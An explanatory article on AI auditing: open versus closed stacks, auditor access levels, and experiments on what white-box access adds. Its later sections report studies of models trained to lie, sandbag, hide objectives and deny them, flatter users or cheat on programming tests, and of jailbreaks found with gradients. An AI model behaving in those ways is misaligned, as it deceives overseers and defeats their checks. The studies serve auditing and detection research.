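# Open and Closed Software Stacks in AI Auditing, and Whether a Middle Ground Works

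## What are the layers of an AI system, and what would an auditor need to see?

An AI audit is an independent check of a claim about an AI system against evidence, ending in a stated conclusion. The claim may come from the developer, as when a company announces that its chatbot will refuse to help anyone build a weapon, or from a law that sets a standard. Auditing is routine in finance and aviation, but it is difficult in AI because the companies behind the best-known systems keep most of the parts secret.

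People disagree about how open an AI system must be for outsiders to audit it. Some say outsiders can audit only what anyone can read, so every part of the system, from the chips to the finished product, has to be open source. Others say a company can show its secrets to chosen auditors under confidentiality terms, and the public needs only the auditors' conclusions. Many arrangements fall between these two. Judging any of them requires knowing the system's parts and which ones a given auditor could see.

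### The stack

A chatbot is a stack of hardware, software and data layers, often from different makers, though it looks like one thing to its user. The table lists the layers roughly from bottom to top.

| Layer | What it is | What a fault there could do | Usually public today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and firmware | The processors, and the code built into them | Produce wrong arithmetic, or give an intruder a hidden way in | No |
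| Drivers and compilers | Programs that translate a model's operations into instructions for a particular chip | Change the model's answers while the model itself stays the same | Partly |
| Frameworks | General libraries for building and running models, such as PyTorch | Spread one bug to every model that uses the library | Yes |
| Training code | The programs and settings that turn data into a model | Drop the wrong documents, or skip a safety step without anyone noticing | Only for fully open models |
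| Training data | The text, images and other material a model learns from | Introduce bias, private records, or the answers to the tests that later grade the model | Rarely |
| Weights | The numbers a model has learned, often billions of them | Carry a harmful behaviour that appears only on a rare trigger | For open-weight models |
| Later fine-tuning | Further training that turns a raw model into an assistant or a specialist | Remove safeguards, or add a slant | The resulting weights sometimes, the data and methods seldom |
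| Serving code | Software that receives requests and sends them to machines running the model | Give some users worse answers than others | Open-source versions exist, but companies keep their own private |
| System prompts and filters | Standing instructions to the model, and programs that block certain inputs or outputs | Change overnight what the product refuses or favours | Some prompts, few filters |
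| Logs | Records of requests, answers and changes to the system | Leave nobody able to reconstruct an incident | No, partly because they hold users' conversations |

A run of faults at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests that even the rows that seem remote from an auditor's concerns can matter. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs. A routing error sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for a coming version with a longer memory. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a change in how the company spread traffic among its machines raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31 (InfoQ, 2025). A misconfiguration on another set of servers corrupted the output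 of three models for several days. A dormant bug in the compiler for Google's TPU chips affected a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

None of these faults were in the weights, so an auditor running a perfect copy of the weights on healthy machines would have found nothing wrong, even though the users' complaints were correct. Even Anthropic's engineers, who had all the code, struggled to diagnose the bugs, because the company runs Claude on chips from three makers and every bug showed up differently on each. Outsiders learned the details only because Anthropic chose to publish them. Anthropic said it does not usually share this much about its infrastructure, in a passage that Willison quoted with approval in a blog post titled *Anthropic*.

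Hardware is the least open layer. According to the web essay *Trust Everything*, a few initiatives have published the design kits that engineers need to lay out a chip for a particular factory process, but only for processes of 130 nanometres and above. The resulting chips are roughly 20 years behind closed hardware and are mostly used for teaching. Progress is faster on partly open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, whose designers publish the chip's logic but keep its physical layout secret. Outsiders can check the logic for mistakes, but they cannot tell what the factory put on the silicon.

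### Open, open-weight and closed

Software is open source when its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share it. For an ordinary program, in practice this means publishing the source code, the human-readable text that a compiler turns into a running program. An AI model has no exact counterpart to source code, which causes much of the confusion about "open" AI.

*Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (Steen-James, 2026) lists three components of a model: the training data, the weights, and the code for preparing the data and training. The developer of a closed system such as ChatGPT or Claude keeps all three private, and outsiders have access only as users. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer may keep the data and training code secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, data, training code and documentation. The usual example is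 Olmo, from the research institute Ai2.

Companies often call open-weight models "open source". In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) compared the licence of Meta's model Llama 3.2 with the established definition of open-source software and found that it failed several clauses. The licence excluded any company with more than 700 million monthly users and prohibited certain uses, but an open-source licence may not discriminate by user or by use. Meta could fix most of this by redrafting the licence. The missing training data is a harder problem. With only the weights, an engineer can adjust the model but cannot retrain it from the start or change its basic design. Nobel and colleagues liken recovering the data from the weights to working out a recipe from the finished cake, because training compresses the data and permanently discards some of it.

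### The dispute over data

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the definition of open-source software, tried to settle what the term means for AI. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition appeared in October 2024. To meet it, as the Open Source Initiative sets out, a developer must provide three things under approved terms:

- the parameters, meaning the weights and other learned settings
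- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that filtered the data
- "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system

The last item caused the trouble. It requires a description of the data, but the data itself may stay private. The developer has to say where all the data came from, how people selected and labelled it, and where others can get any of it that is public or for sale.

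The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains why the open-source AI definition does not require publication of all training data. Some data, such as patients' records, cannot lawfully be shared, and the Initiative wants open-source medical AI to be possible. Other data may lawfully be used for training but not republished. All Things Open, a publisher on open-source subjects, cites the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining, which work this way. Countries also define the public domain differently, so a text's legal status can vary from one to another. The Initiative argues that if the definition required publication of all data, open-source AI would shrink to the tiny niche of models trainable on open data, while closed competitors kept training on everything else.

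The Initiative also makes a more principled argument, that training data is not source code. People write the code for the Linux kernel and anyone can rebuild the running program from it, whereas a language model acquires its behaviour in training, which even its makers have trouble repeating exactly. Volunteers who examined existing systems during the drafting concluded that the code for training and data processing mattered more for modifying a model than the data did.

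Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thought the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI was terrible. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024), he argued that a definition allowing secret training data makes no sense, because the data programs a neural network and is therefore its source code. A contributor to the Initiative's forum had made the same point with a thought experiment, in the thread *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*. Anyone with the source code could rebuild the database program PostgreSQL at once if every compiled copy vanished, but nobody outside Meta could recreate Llama's weights if every copy of them vanished.

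Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, replied under Schneier's post that the definition does not permit secret data at all, and that a developer must release everything the law allows it to share. The text of version 1.0 is weaker, requiring a full description and listings of where to find data. The requirement to share whatever data can be shared comes from the Initiative's FAQ.

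Schneier granted that medical and other private data pose a real problem, and proposed calling such models "open weights" instead. That would settle the label, but the Initiative's definition would still be a poor fit for auditing because it was built around the freedom to modify a system, which is not what an auditor needs. A developer's description of its data may well be enough for a hospital that wants to build a similar model from its own patients' records. But an auditor who suspects that the data contained private records or benchmark answers would still have to check whether the description is accurate.

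When the Initiative's volunteers tried out the definition, they found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) records that the definition did not gain support and that people now speak of "open weight" models and "AI openness". In *What the OSS Summit Says About OSS in 2026* (2026), a report from an industry conference, the analyst firm RedMonk found no consensus on licences for data, or even on who should decide. RedMonk has also proposed replacing the yes-or-no test with a sliding scale, with separate names for models that come with full training code, models with openly licensed weights, and models whose weights anyone may inspect but not freely use. In November 2026 the Initiative began a series of meetings on the definition's future, the *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

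### Who audits, and what they can see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe an audit as a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. They chose the organisation as the unit because a model can pass every test while its developer stores the weights carelessly or runs a version without safeguards in-house, and an auditor who looks only at the model will miss both. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, similarly divides audits by scope into those of the model, the application built on it, and the governance around both. Diakopoulos also cautions that an audit produces information that somebody else still has to act on.

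Auditors also differ in their relationship to the company. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors on the company's staff, external auditors whom the company hires, and third-party auditors whom it does not hire, such as regulators and journalists. Brundage and colleagues use "third party" more loosely, and the term can include an auditor the company pays to do the audit.

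How much an auditor can find depends on their access to the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) supplies the standard terms for the levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, as any user does. That is enough to run a set of test questions or try prompts that might get past the model's safeguards. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. An auditor searching for an input that breaks the safeguards can use these probabilities to tell whether an attempt is getting closer, even when the model still refuses.

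White-box access lets an auditor examine and run the model without restriction. The auditor can read the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes while it handles an input. The auditor can also compute gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would shift the result, so that a program can search for weaknesses systematically. Finally, the auditor can fine-tune the model to see whether a little further training brings out an ability that the developer had only suppressed. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for a variant in which the auditor can do all of this through a controlled interface but cannot copy the weights.

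Outside-the-box access covers how people made the system and how they use it, including training data, code, documents, deployment details and the developer's own test results. It neither includes white-box access nor comes with it, because an auditor cannot read the training data off the weights or query the model with documents alone. An open-weight release therefore gives everyone white-box access but often very little outside-the-box access. A fully open release provides much of both, though it may still leave out the filters or logs of any product that a company builds on the model.

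Researchers differ on how much of this an audit needs. Cen and Alur recommend black-box access as the minimum because it exposes no trade secrets, costs little, works the same way on any kind of model, and allows tests before release. They think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary, because auditors cannot tailor a repeatable procedure to every system. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every possible input, and a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. With only black-box access, auditors also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters if another customer uses the model without the filter. The two groups disagree less than they seem to, since Cen and Alur concede that black-box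 tests cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

### Three questions an audit may ask

Part of the disagreement dissolves once one asks what the auditor is trying to find out.

An auditor may want to know what the system does, such as whether it gives worse advice to some groups of people or explains how to make a nerve agent when the request is phrased as fiction. An auditor can learn a fair amount about this with black-box access. More access mostly makes the search for such behavior faster and more thorough.

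Outsiders who have only the weights can at best make an educated guess about why a system behaves as it does. Nobel and colleagues mention, for example, some language models' frequent use of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data. Not knowing the cause matters more when a system gives biased lending or hiring advice, because the remedy depends on the cause. One of the Open Source Initiative's main complaints about open-weight releases is that, without training code or intermediate snapshots of the model, auditors cannot work out when and where a bias entered. Olmo's developers publish both, and researchers have used these to add new facts to the training data and watch the model memorise and forget them, as Steen-James recounts.

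Finally, an auditor needs to know whether the system examined is the one in use. The Claude bugs show why this matters, and companies also change their systems constantly on purpose. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every audit report to state the conditions under which it stops being valid. Publishing the code and weights does not solve the problem, because a company can run something else on its servers, and reading the published version will not reveal the difference.

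Black-box testing is otherwise the weakest kind of access, but it has the often overlooked advantage of testing the live product. Cen and Alur emphasize that evidence from such queries unmistakably comes from the system in question. An auditor's queries can still miss a fault, however. Many Claude users saw nothing unusual during the routing error, and an auditor could easily have been one of them.

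### The two positions

Steen-James, writing for the Open Source Initiative, takes a moderate position in favour of openness. The weights give some insight to a user who wants to know why a model gave a certain answer, or whether to trust it, but a full inspection also requires the training code and either the data or a detailed account of it. Under an open licence, nobody has to ask permission to inspect them. With closed models, Nobel and colleagues explain, the developer decides who looks, how much they see and what they may do with the information, and everyone else has to take the company's word.

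Steen-James's three components leave out much of the stack, including chips, drivers and logs. Some free-software developers extend the demand for openness down to the processor, because a check is only as reliable as the machine that performs it. Schneier's version is stricter than Steen-James's only about data.

Brundage and colleagues, more than 40 authors from research institutes, universities and evaluation firms, argue for selective disclosure, at least for the most capable closed models. They think publication is inadequate because many details that bear on safety are confidential for good reason, and much of the rest means little without an expert to interpret it. Publishing how a safeguard works, for instance, can help someone defeat it. They would instead give independent auditors deep access to model internals, training records, staff and governance papers, and have the auditors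 publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Companies already give financial auditors access to their accounts, and hired hackers access to their networks, on similar terms.

They define four levels of confidence that such an audit can give. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all leading systems. The most advanced companies should soon reach the second, where auditors see more secret information and rely less on the company's own statements. At the top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The paper acknowledges that the upper two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, which is a large concession because sceptics worry most about companies that deceive their auditors.

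Both camps want auditors to see far more than a chat window, but they disagree about who the auditors should be. Openness lets people the company would never have picked examine its systems, but they see only what the company can publish. An open licence on one model reveals nothing about the meeting at which managers decided to release it, or about another model that the company uses only in-house. Auditors with confidential access can learn about both, but the public then has to trust them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditing firms, and a body to audit the auditors. Until such rules exist, they write, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on their secrets.

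## How much does seeing inside a system improve an audit?

Casper et al. and Cen and Alur took opposing views on access in 2024, both arguing mostly from principle and from research on other questions. Since then, several groups have tested the question directly. They give auditors different amounts of access to the same system, whose faults the researchers already know, and count how often the auditors get it right. The results don't fully support either view. Seeing inside the model helps very little in some audits, while in others auditors without that access do about as well as chance.

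### The case for looking inside

Gradients let an auditor search for a prompt that produces a forbidden output. The auditor computes which small changes to a prompt would make that output more likely, makes the most promising change, and repeats. Casper and colleagues point out that the resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so a person typing plausible requests would almost never find them. They also note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed one. This supports the use of white-box methods, but it also means outsiders can sometimes benefit from these methods without the company's permission.

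Activations can sometimes support a claim that no list of test answers could. The same paper gives the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. An auditor with black-box access can collect conversations in which it does not pander, but it may do so in the next one. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small program to guess from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no such program succeeds, that is fairly strong evidence that the model lacks the information it would need to pander. But a capable chatbot will often pick up a user's politics from what the user writes, and a successful guess doesn't show that the chatbot panders, since a model can carry information without acting on it. Casper's group call these methods imperfect, and a deliberately planted backdoor may escape any inspection of the weights.

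Auditors who can fine-tune a model can learn what someone who stole it, or a customer who pays for fine-tuning access, could get out of it. This matters because researchers have repeatedly restored models' suppressed abilities by fine-tuning them on a small number of harmful examples.

Some of the most concrete findings that Casper and colleagues cite required no access to a model. People searched widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that earlier checks had missed. An auditor who knows how a developer made a model can also better decide what to test for. If an unrepresentative group produced its training examples, the auditor can test for the biases that such a group would bring.

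Their last complaint is that the reasons a language model gives when asked often do not match how it reached its answer. This matters in the European Union, where people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to learn the reasons for it.

### The case for judging by results

Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, answered the paper point by point in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on the blog mathbabe. She gets historical records from the company being audited, sometimes because a regulator insists, and looks at "how actual people were actually treated by these systems" rather than inventing test inputs and hoping they are the right ones.

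O'Neil accepts several of the complaints about black-box access but denies that they matter. Black-box access does not show which component failed, but in her view an audit only has to decide whether something is going wrong, such as a health company's algorithm treating Black patients badly. Finding the cause is the repairer's job. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have a reason to report faults, or at least the fixable ones. O'Neil also does not care whether the model's internal reasoning is flawed, so long as the system keeps passing a good battery of discrimination tests.

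For example, suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and its records cover 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. The model approved 300 applicants from group A (60%) and 225 from group B (45%), so the gap is 15 percentage points and the ratio of the two rates is 45/60, or 0.75. The auditor needs only two columns of the bank's records to calculate these figures, the applicant's group and the decision. Examining the inside of the model would change neither figure, because both describe the decisions it made.

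What limits the auditor here is the number of decisions. The usual margin of error for a difference between two rates is

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.45 × 0.55/500) ≈ 0.061,

so the true gap probably lies between 9 and 21 points. With 50 applicants in each group the margin grows to about 19 points, and the same gap could be chance. With 5,000 in each it shrinks to about 2.

The gap does not show why the model treats the groups differently. For example, applicants in group B may have lower incomes. O'Neil would leave that question to others, but a court deciding whether the bank broke the law might have to answer it.

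New York City requires this kind of audit by law. An employer who uses an automated hiring tool needs an independent bias audit from within the past year, in which the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Cen and Alur, who use the law as a case study, found gaps in the data rules. The auditor may not infer a missing race or sex, so applicants who did not state theirs are not counted, and an employer with many records may have too few usable ones. In that case, the auditor may run made-up test applicants through the tool, which requires black-box access as well as records. The rules do not specify how to construct these applicants, though the choice can change the result.

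Records have other limits that O'Neil's post does not mention. A model that nobody has used yet has no records. Averages over thousands of ordinary cases will not reveal a chatbot that helps one user in a million build a weapon. The company under audit usually supplies the records, and it may have reasons to alter them in its favor.

Cen and Alur settle on black-box access after considering the alternatives. Training data alone cannot establish how a model behaves, because the same data can produce different models depending on the training settings and the random numbers that training starts from. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues give the example of a hiring system, where one dataset can produce either a discriminatory model or a fair one. Knowing the training procedure without the data leaves the same uncertainty. To determine what the system does, an auditor needs access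 to the trained model. Black-box access lets the auditor test how the model responds to inputs, and access to the weights also lets the auditor inspect its internals.

Cen and Alur give one case in which reading the design would have helped. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the formula in 2017 could at least have asked about the weighting.

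Lawyers earlier debated a similar question about source code. In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues opposed the then dominant view that transparency would make automated decisions accountable. They argued that disclosing source code is often unnecessary for showing that a process is fair, because computer science offers other ways to prove that a program followed a rule, and often insufficient, because code is too complex for readers to predict its outcomes. The argument that disclosure is insufficient is stronger for machine learning, because a fair lending model and an unfair one can have identical training code.

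Kroll's group were also sceptical of auditing outcomes. They saw technical limits and worried that *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court decision on promotion exams for firefighters, might stop an organisation from correcting a bias that an audit had found. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that bias often comes from society rather than the code, so no technical safeguard can guarantee a fair result and somebody still has to check the outcomes. Kim seems right on this point, since the bank's software in the loan example need not mention the groups at all.

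### Varying access, data and computing power

In November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho, one of whom also co-wrote the 2024 paper, tested this question in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They observe that the debate about access neglects two other things an auditor may lack, data and computing power. They varied all three together on three audit tasks.

The auditor is a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. The models under audit compute in layers, each passing its numbers to the next. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's final output. Higher levels add the raw score or probabilities behind that output, then the hidden layers one by one, starting with the one nearest the output and working back. Data means the number of queries or transcripts the probe can use,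 and computing power means the probe's size.

| | Fairness | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How big is the gap in average prediction between two groups? | Does the reported answer belong to the auditor's query, or to some other input? | Is the chatbot lying? |
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
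| Levels of access | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Text of the reply, word probabilities, six hidden layers |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
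| Score | Average error | AUROC | AUROC |

Researchers trained probes 64 times for each combination of three resources, including access and data, and looked for combinations that scored equally well. If a probe with little access and a lot of data scores as well as one with more access and less data, an auditor could trade one resource for the other.

**Fairness.** Access mattered least here. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. An error of 0.01 is one percentage point of the gap. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes, while seeing more of the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is probably because, as in the loan example, the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. The classifiers had only five inputs each and learned from synthetic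 data, but that reasoning should hold for larger models too.

Discovering which group a model treats badly is harder than measuring a gap between two named groups. Liu and Yang (2026) tested the harder task in *Computation, not weight access*, using small networks that predict whether a patient will die within a month of a brain haemorrhage. They trained one network on simulated records that were missing many deaths of women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated that group's risk. They then asked the language model GPT-6 Astra to find any group with distorted predictions. With a tool for running calculations, Astra found the women farmers in all three runs with the weights and in all three with only the network's predictions. Without the tool, it found them in at most two of three runs, even with all the weights in its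 prompt.

A simple search program using only the network's predictions also found the group, in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70 and the people who wrote it knew what sort of bias to look for. Repairing the network was the only task that required the weights, and Astra did it worst. These results fit O'Neil's division of labour fairly well. But the biased network had only 11 inputs and 209 weights, so an auditor could test it on every kind of patient, whereas nobody can cover a chatbot's possible inputs that way.

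Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that the results of a black-box audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice, which assumes that the developer returns the model's real response to each query. In the second task, the developer swaps the responses. When the auditor sends a query, the developer looks for a similar input that gets the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, and returns the model's response to that input instead. The bank in the earlier example could use this method to remove the 15-point gap from its audit results without changing any loan decisions.

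The metric for this task is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The probe gives every answer a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. If two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the false answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5.

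The probes scored about 0.50 with only the yes-or-no predictions, regardless of their size or number of queries, because the word "approved" contains no details of the application that produced it. Adding the raw score then raised the result by 0.08, averaged over the different amounts of data and computing power. The hidden layer next to the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer next to the input 0.05. Goyal and colleagues think the layer next to the input helps because it retains details of the query that later layers lose. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, mainly when the probe had access to the model's internals.

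Those gains bring the average to roughly 0.69 with every layer visible, so the task is still difficult but no longer hopeless. A careless cheat is much easier to catch. When the researchers let the developer simply substitute the nearest input with the opposite prediction, auditors could detect the swap from the raw scores almost every time, because such inputs are close to the model's decision boundary. A thorough cheat might also fake the hidden layers, though that is harder because they have to be consistent with each other. Proving that the tested model is the one in use is a separate problem.

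For the third task, detecting lies, the researchers used transcripts in which a language model judges whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is a city. Some models had instructions to be truthful and others to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

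More data could make up for much of the missing access, though on average not all of it. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90. With one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 on just 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. The first hidden layer added 0.13 on average and each later one 0.01 or less, so an auditor might get nearly the full benefit from a single layer. But results varied widely between models. From the text alone, probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping. An access rule based on Gemma would therefore give auditors too little access to Mistral.

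The probes did far worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. In one new setting, a model falsely denied knowing an answer because the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, it deliberately chose the wrong option in a multiple-choice question, and in a third, it misdescribed its own character. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Once the probes had access to hidden layers, more data usually made their performance slightly worse, and more access also made it worse on some lies.

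Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes learned features specific to one kind of lie. The activations may also have contained traces of the instruction to deceive, which was in the model's input but not the probe's. Either way, an auditor who reports 0.99 from a test like this has shown very little about how well the detector will catch lies the model tells without being instructed to.

Training probes on a broader set of examples seems to help. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts covering 28 families of falsehood and trained larger probes on them. They then tested a probe on two models that researchers had trained to pursue hidden goals. Both models deny having a certain goal, but one of them is lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the denials look the same, so someone reading only these transcripts can do no better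 than guess. The probe told the two models apart with an AUROC of 0.995. An earlier group had found probes ineffective in the same setting, so access to the activations evidently was not enough without a good method.

Even a probe with a score that high can raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. At one setting, the probe caught 94% of the lying denials and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. If one reply in a thousand were a lie, the same error rates would produce about thirty false alarms for every lie caught.

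### Looking for something nobody has described

In the experiments so far, the auditors knew what kind of fault they were looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested auditors without that knowledge in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Reward models are programs that grade a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained a language model to do whatever it had learned that reward models favour, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model, and three found the objective. Their methods included a tool that breaks activations down into readable features, prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour, and searches of the training data. Goyal and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence for access, because a team with the weights and training data succeeded while the team limited to sending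 queries through an interface failed.

The game shows that such an audit can work, but it is weaker evidence for the value of white-box access than people sometimes suggest. It involved one model, and only one team had restricted access. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which absence hurt it more. Searching the training data is an outside-the-box method and doesn't require the weights.

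The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Some models had been trained to hide their abilities, and the auditors got more access between rounds. The auditors classified one model in five correctly using prompts and activations, and only two in five once they could also fine-tune the models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour.

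With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tools, none of which looked inside the model, raised this to between 52% and 58%. One lets the investigator write the opening words of the model's reply. Another has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which can bring out things it learned to conceal when speaking as the assistant. The third drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text. All three used a second AI model to supply many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than ordinary chat. These are black-box tools by the usual definition, but an auditor using them needs control over the raw text that enters the model, which a customer using a chat window does not normally have.

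White-box tools gave mixed results. On the easiest models to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three or four points. One tool, which steers activations toward honesty, made some models falsely confess to misbehaviour. The investigator followed these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

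Seeing inside the model did help in some cases. On one type of model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, ordinary chat exposed the bias in 1 of 16 runs. Showing the investigator readable features from the activations raised that to 8, and a tool that describes activations in plain language raised it to 14. But writing the opening words of the reply, with the second model's help, exposed the bias in 15 runs.

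Sheshadri and colleagues attribute much of the disappointing result to the investigator, which sometimes failed to use a helpful tool and sometimes drew the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. For one model that cheats on programming tests, the activations pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model even by the standards of early 2026, and a stronger one might get more out of the same access. The hidden behaviours were also artificial. Training that targets one narrow behaviour tends to leave readable traces in a model, so a fault that arises by accident over a long training run may be harder to find, with or without the weights.

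## What did X's publication of its feed code let outsiders check?

Researchers had built or chosen the models in these auditing experiments. X, the social network formerly called Twitter, has published parts of the software behind a product in daily use. The software picks posts for the "For You" feed, which users see by default when they open the app. Users have complained for years that the company boosts some accounts and quietly hides others, and Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that the complaints began before Elon Musk bought the company.

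Twitter published some of its feed code in March 2023. X published code for a rebuilt system in January 2026 and added to it in May and August. No other major social network has published any of its recommendation algorithm, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). But the January 2026 release left out important numbers of a kind that Twitter had published in 2023.

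### How the feed picks posts

The current feed uses a neural network adapted from Grok, the language model of Musk's company xAI. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, went through the January 2026 code in detail. Whenever a user asks for a new feed, the software works through these steps:

1. It fetches candidate posts. A component named Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix, looks for posts by everyone else. It converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers most resemble the user's.
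2. It filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from a blocked account or with a muted word.
3. Phoenix predicts how this user would react to each remaining post. The January version estimated the probabilities of 15 actions, including liking the post, replying to it, reporting it and blocking its author.
4. It multiplies each probability by a fixed number, the signal weight for that action, and adds up the results. Annoying actions have negative weights. It then lowers the scores of posts from strangers and of repeated posts by one author, and sorts the list.
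5. A last filter removes deleted posts, spam and violent material.

The signal weights are a short list of settings, one per action. Phoenix's separate model weights determine the probabilities. To reproduce one person's feed, an outsider needs both sets of weights, that person's history and the pool of posts.

### The first release

The system that Twitter published on March 31, 2023 was older but had the same general design. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) called the release highly redacted but found no sign that the published parts were fake. The most useful find was a ranking formula in a documentation file. It weighted a like at half a retweet, a reply at 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered at 75 retweets.

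Readers also found that Twitter labelled posts by Musk, by prominent Democrats and by prominent Republicans, and kept statistics on how often its system served them. Twitter soon deleted this code. Leibniz-HBI quotes the media researcher Gregor Wiedemann as saying that the earlier code revealed preferences for Musk's posts. Messing's reading is more cautious and better supported. The labels fed a system for evaluating experiments, so they show that engineers watched how a change would affect Musk, not that the ranking favoured him. Messing did think the labels were the kind of tool one would want for studying whether Twitter boosted Musk's posts, which press reports said it might have done.

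The code did show one explicit boost, for paying subscribers, whose scores could double among people who did not follow them and quadruple among those who did. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warns against reading this as two to four times the audience. A higher score brings more early views and therefore more reactions, which change later scores. Depending on the user and the post, the gain in reach could be less than double or more than fourfold. Only Twitter could know the actual gain, and only if it had run an experiment to measure it.

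Messing could also correct other readers because the code was public. Some had reported that Twitter was suppressing posts about Ukraine, but the relevant code belonged to Spaces, its live audio product. Others thought they had found secret ranking settings, but those belonged to a search tool.

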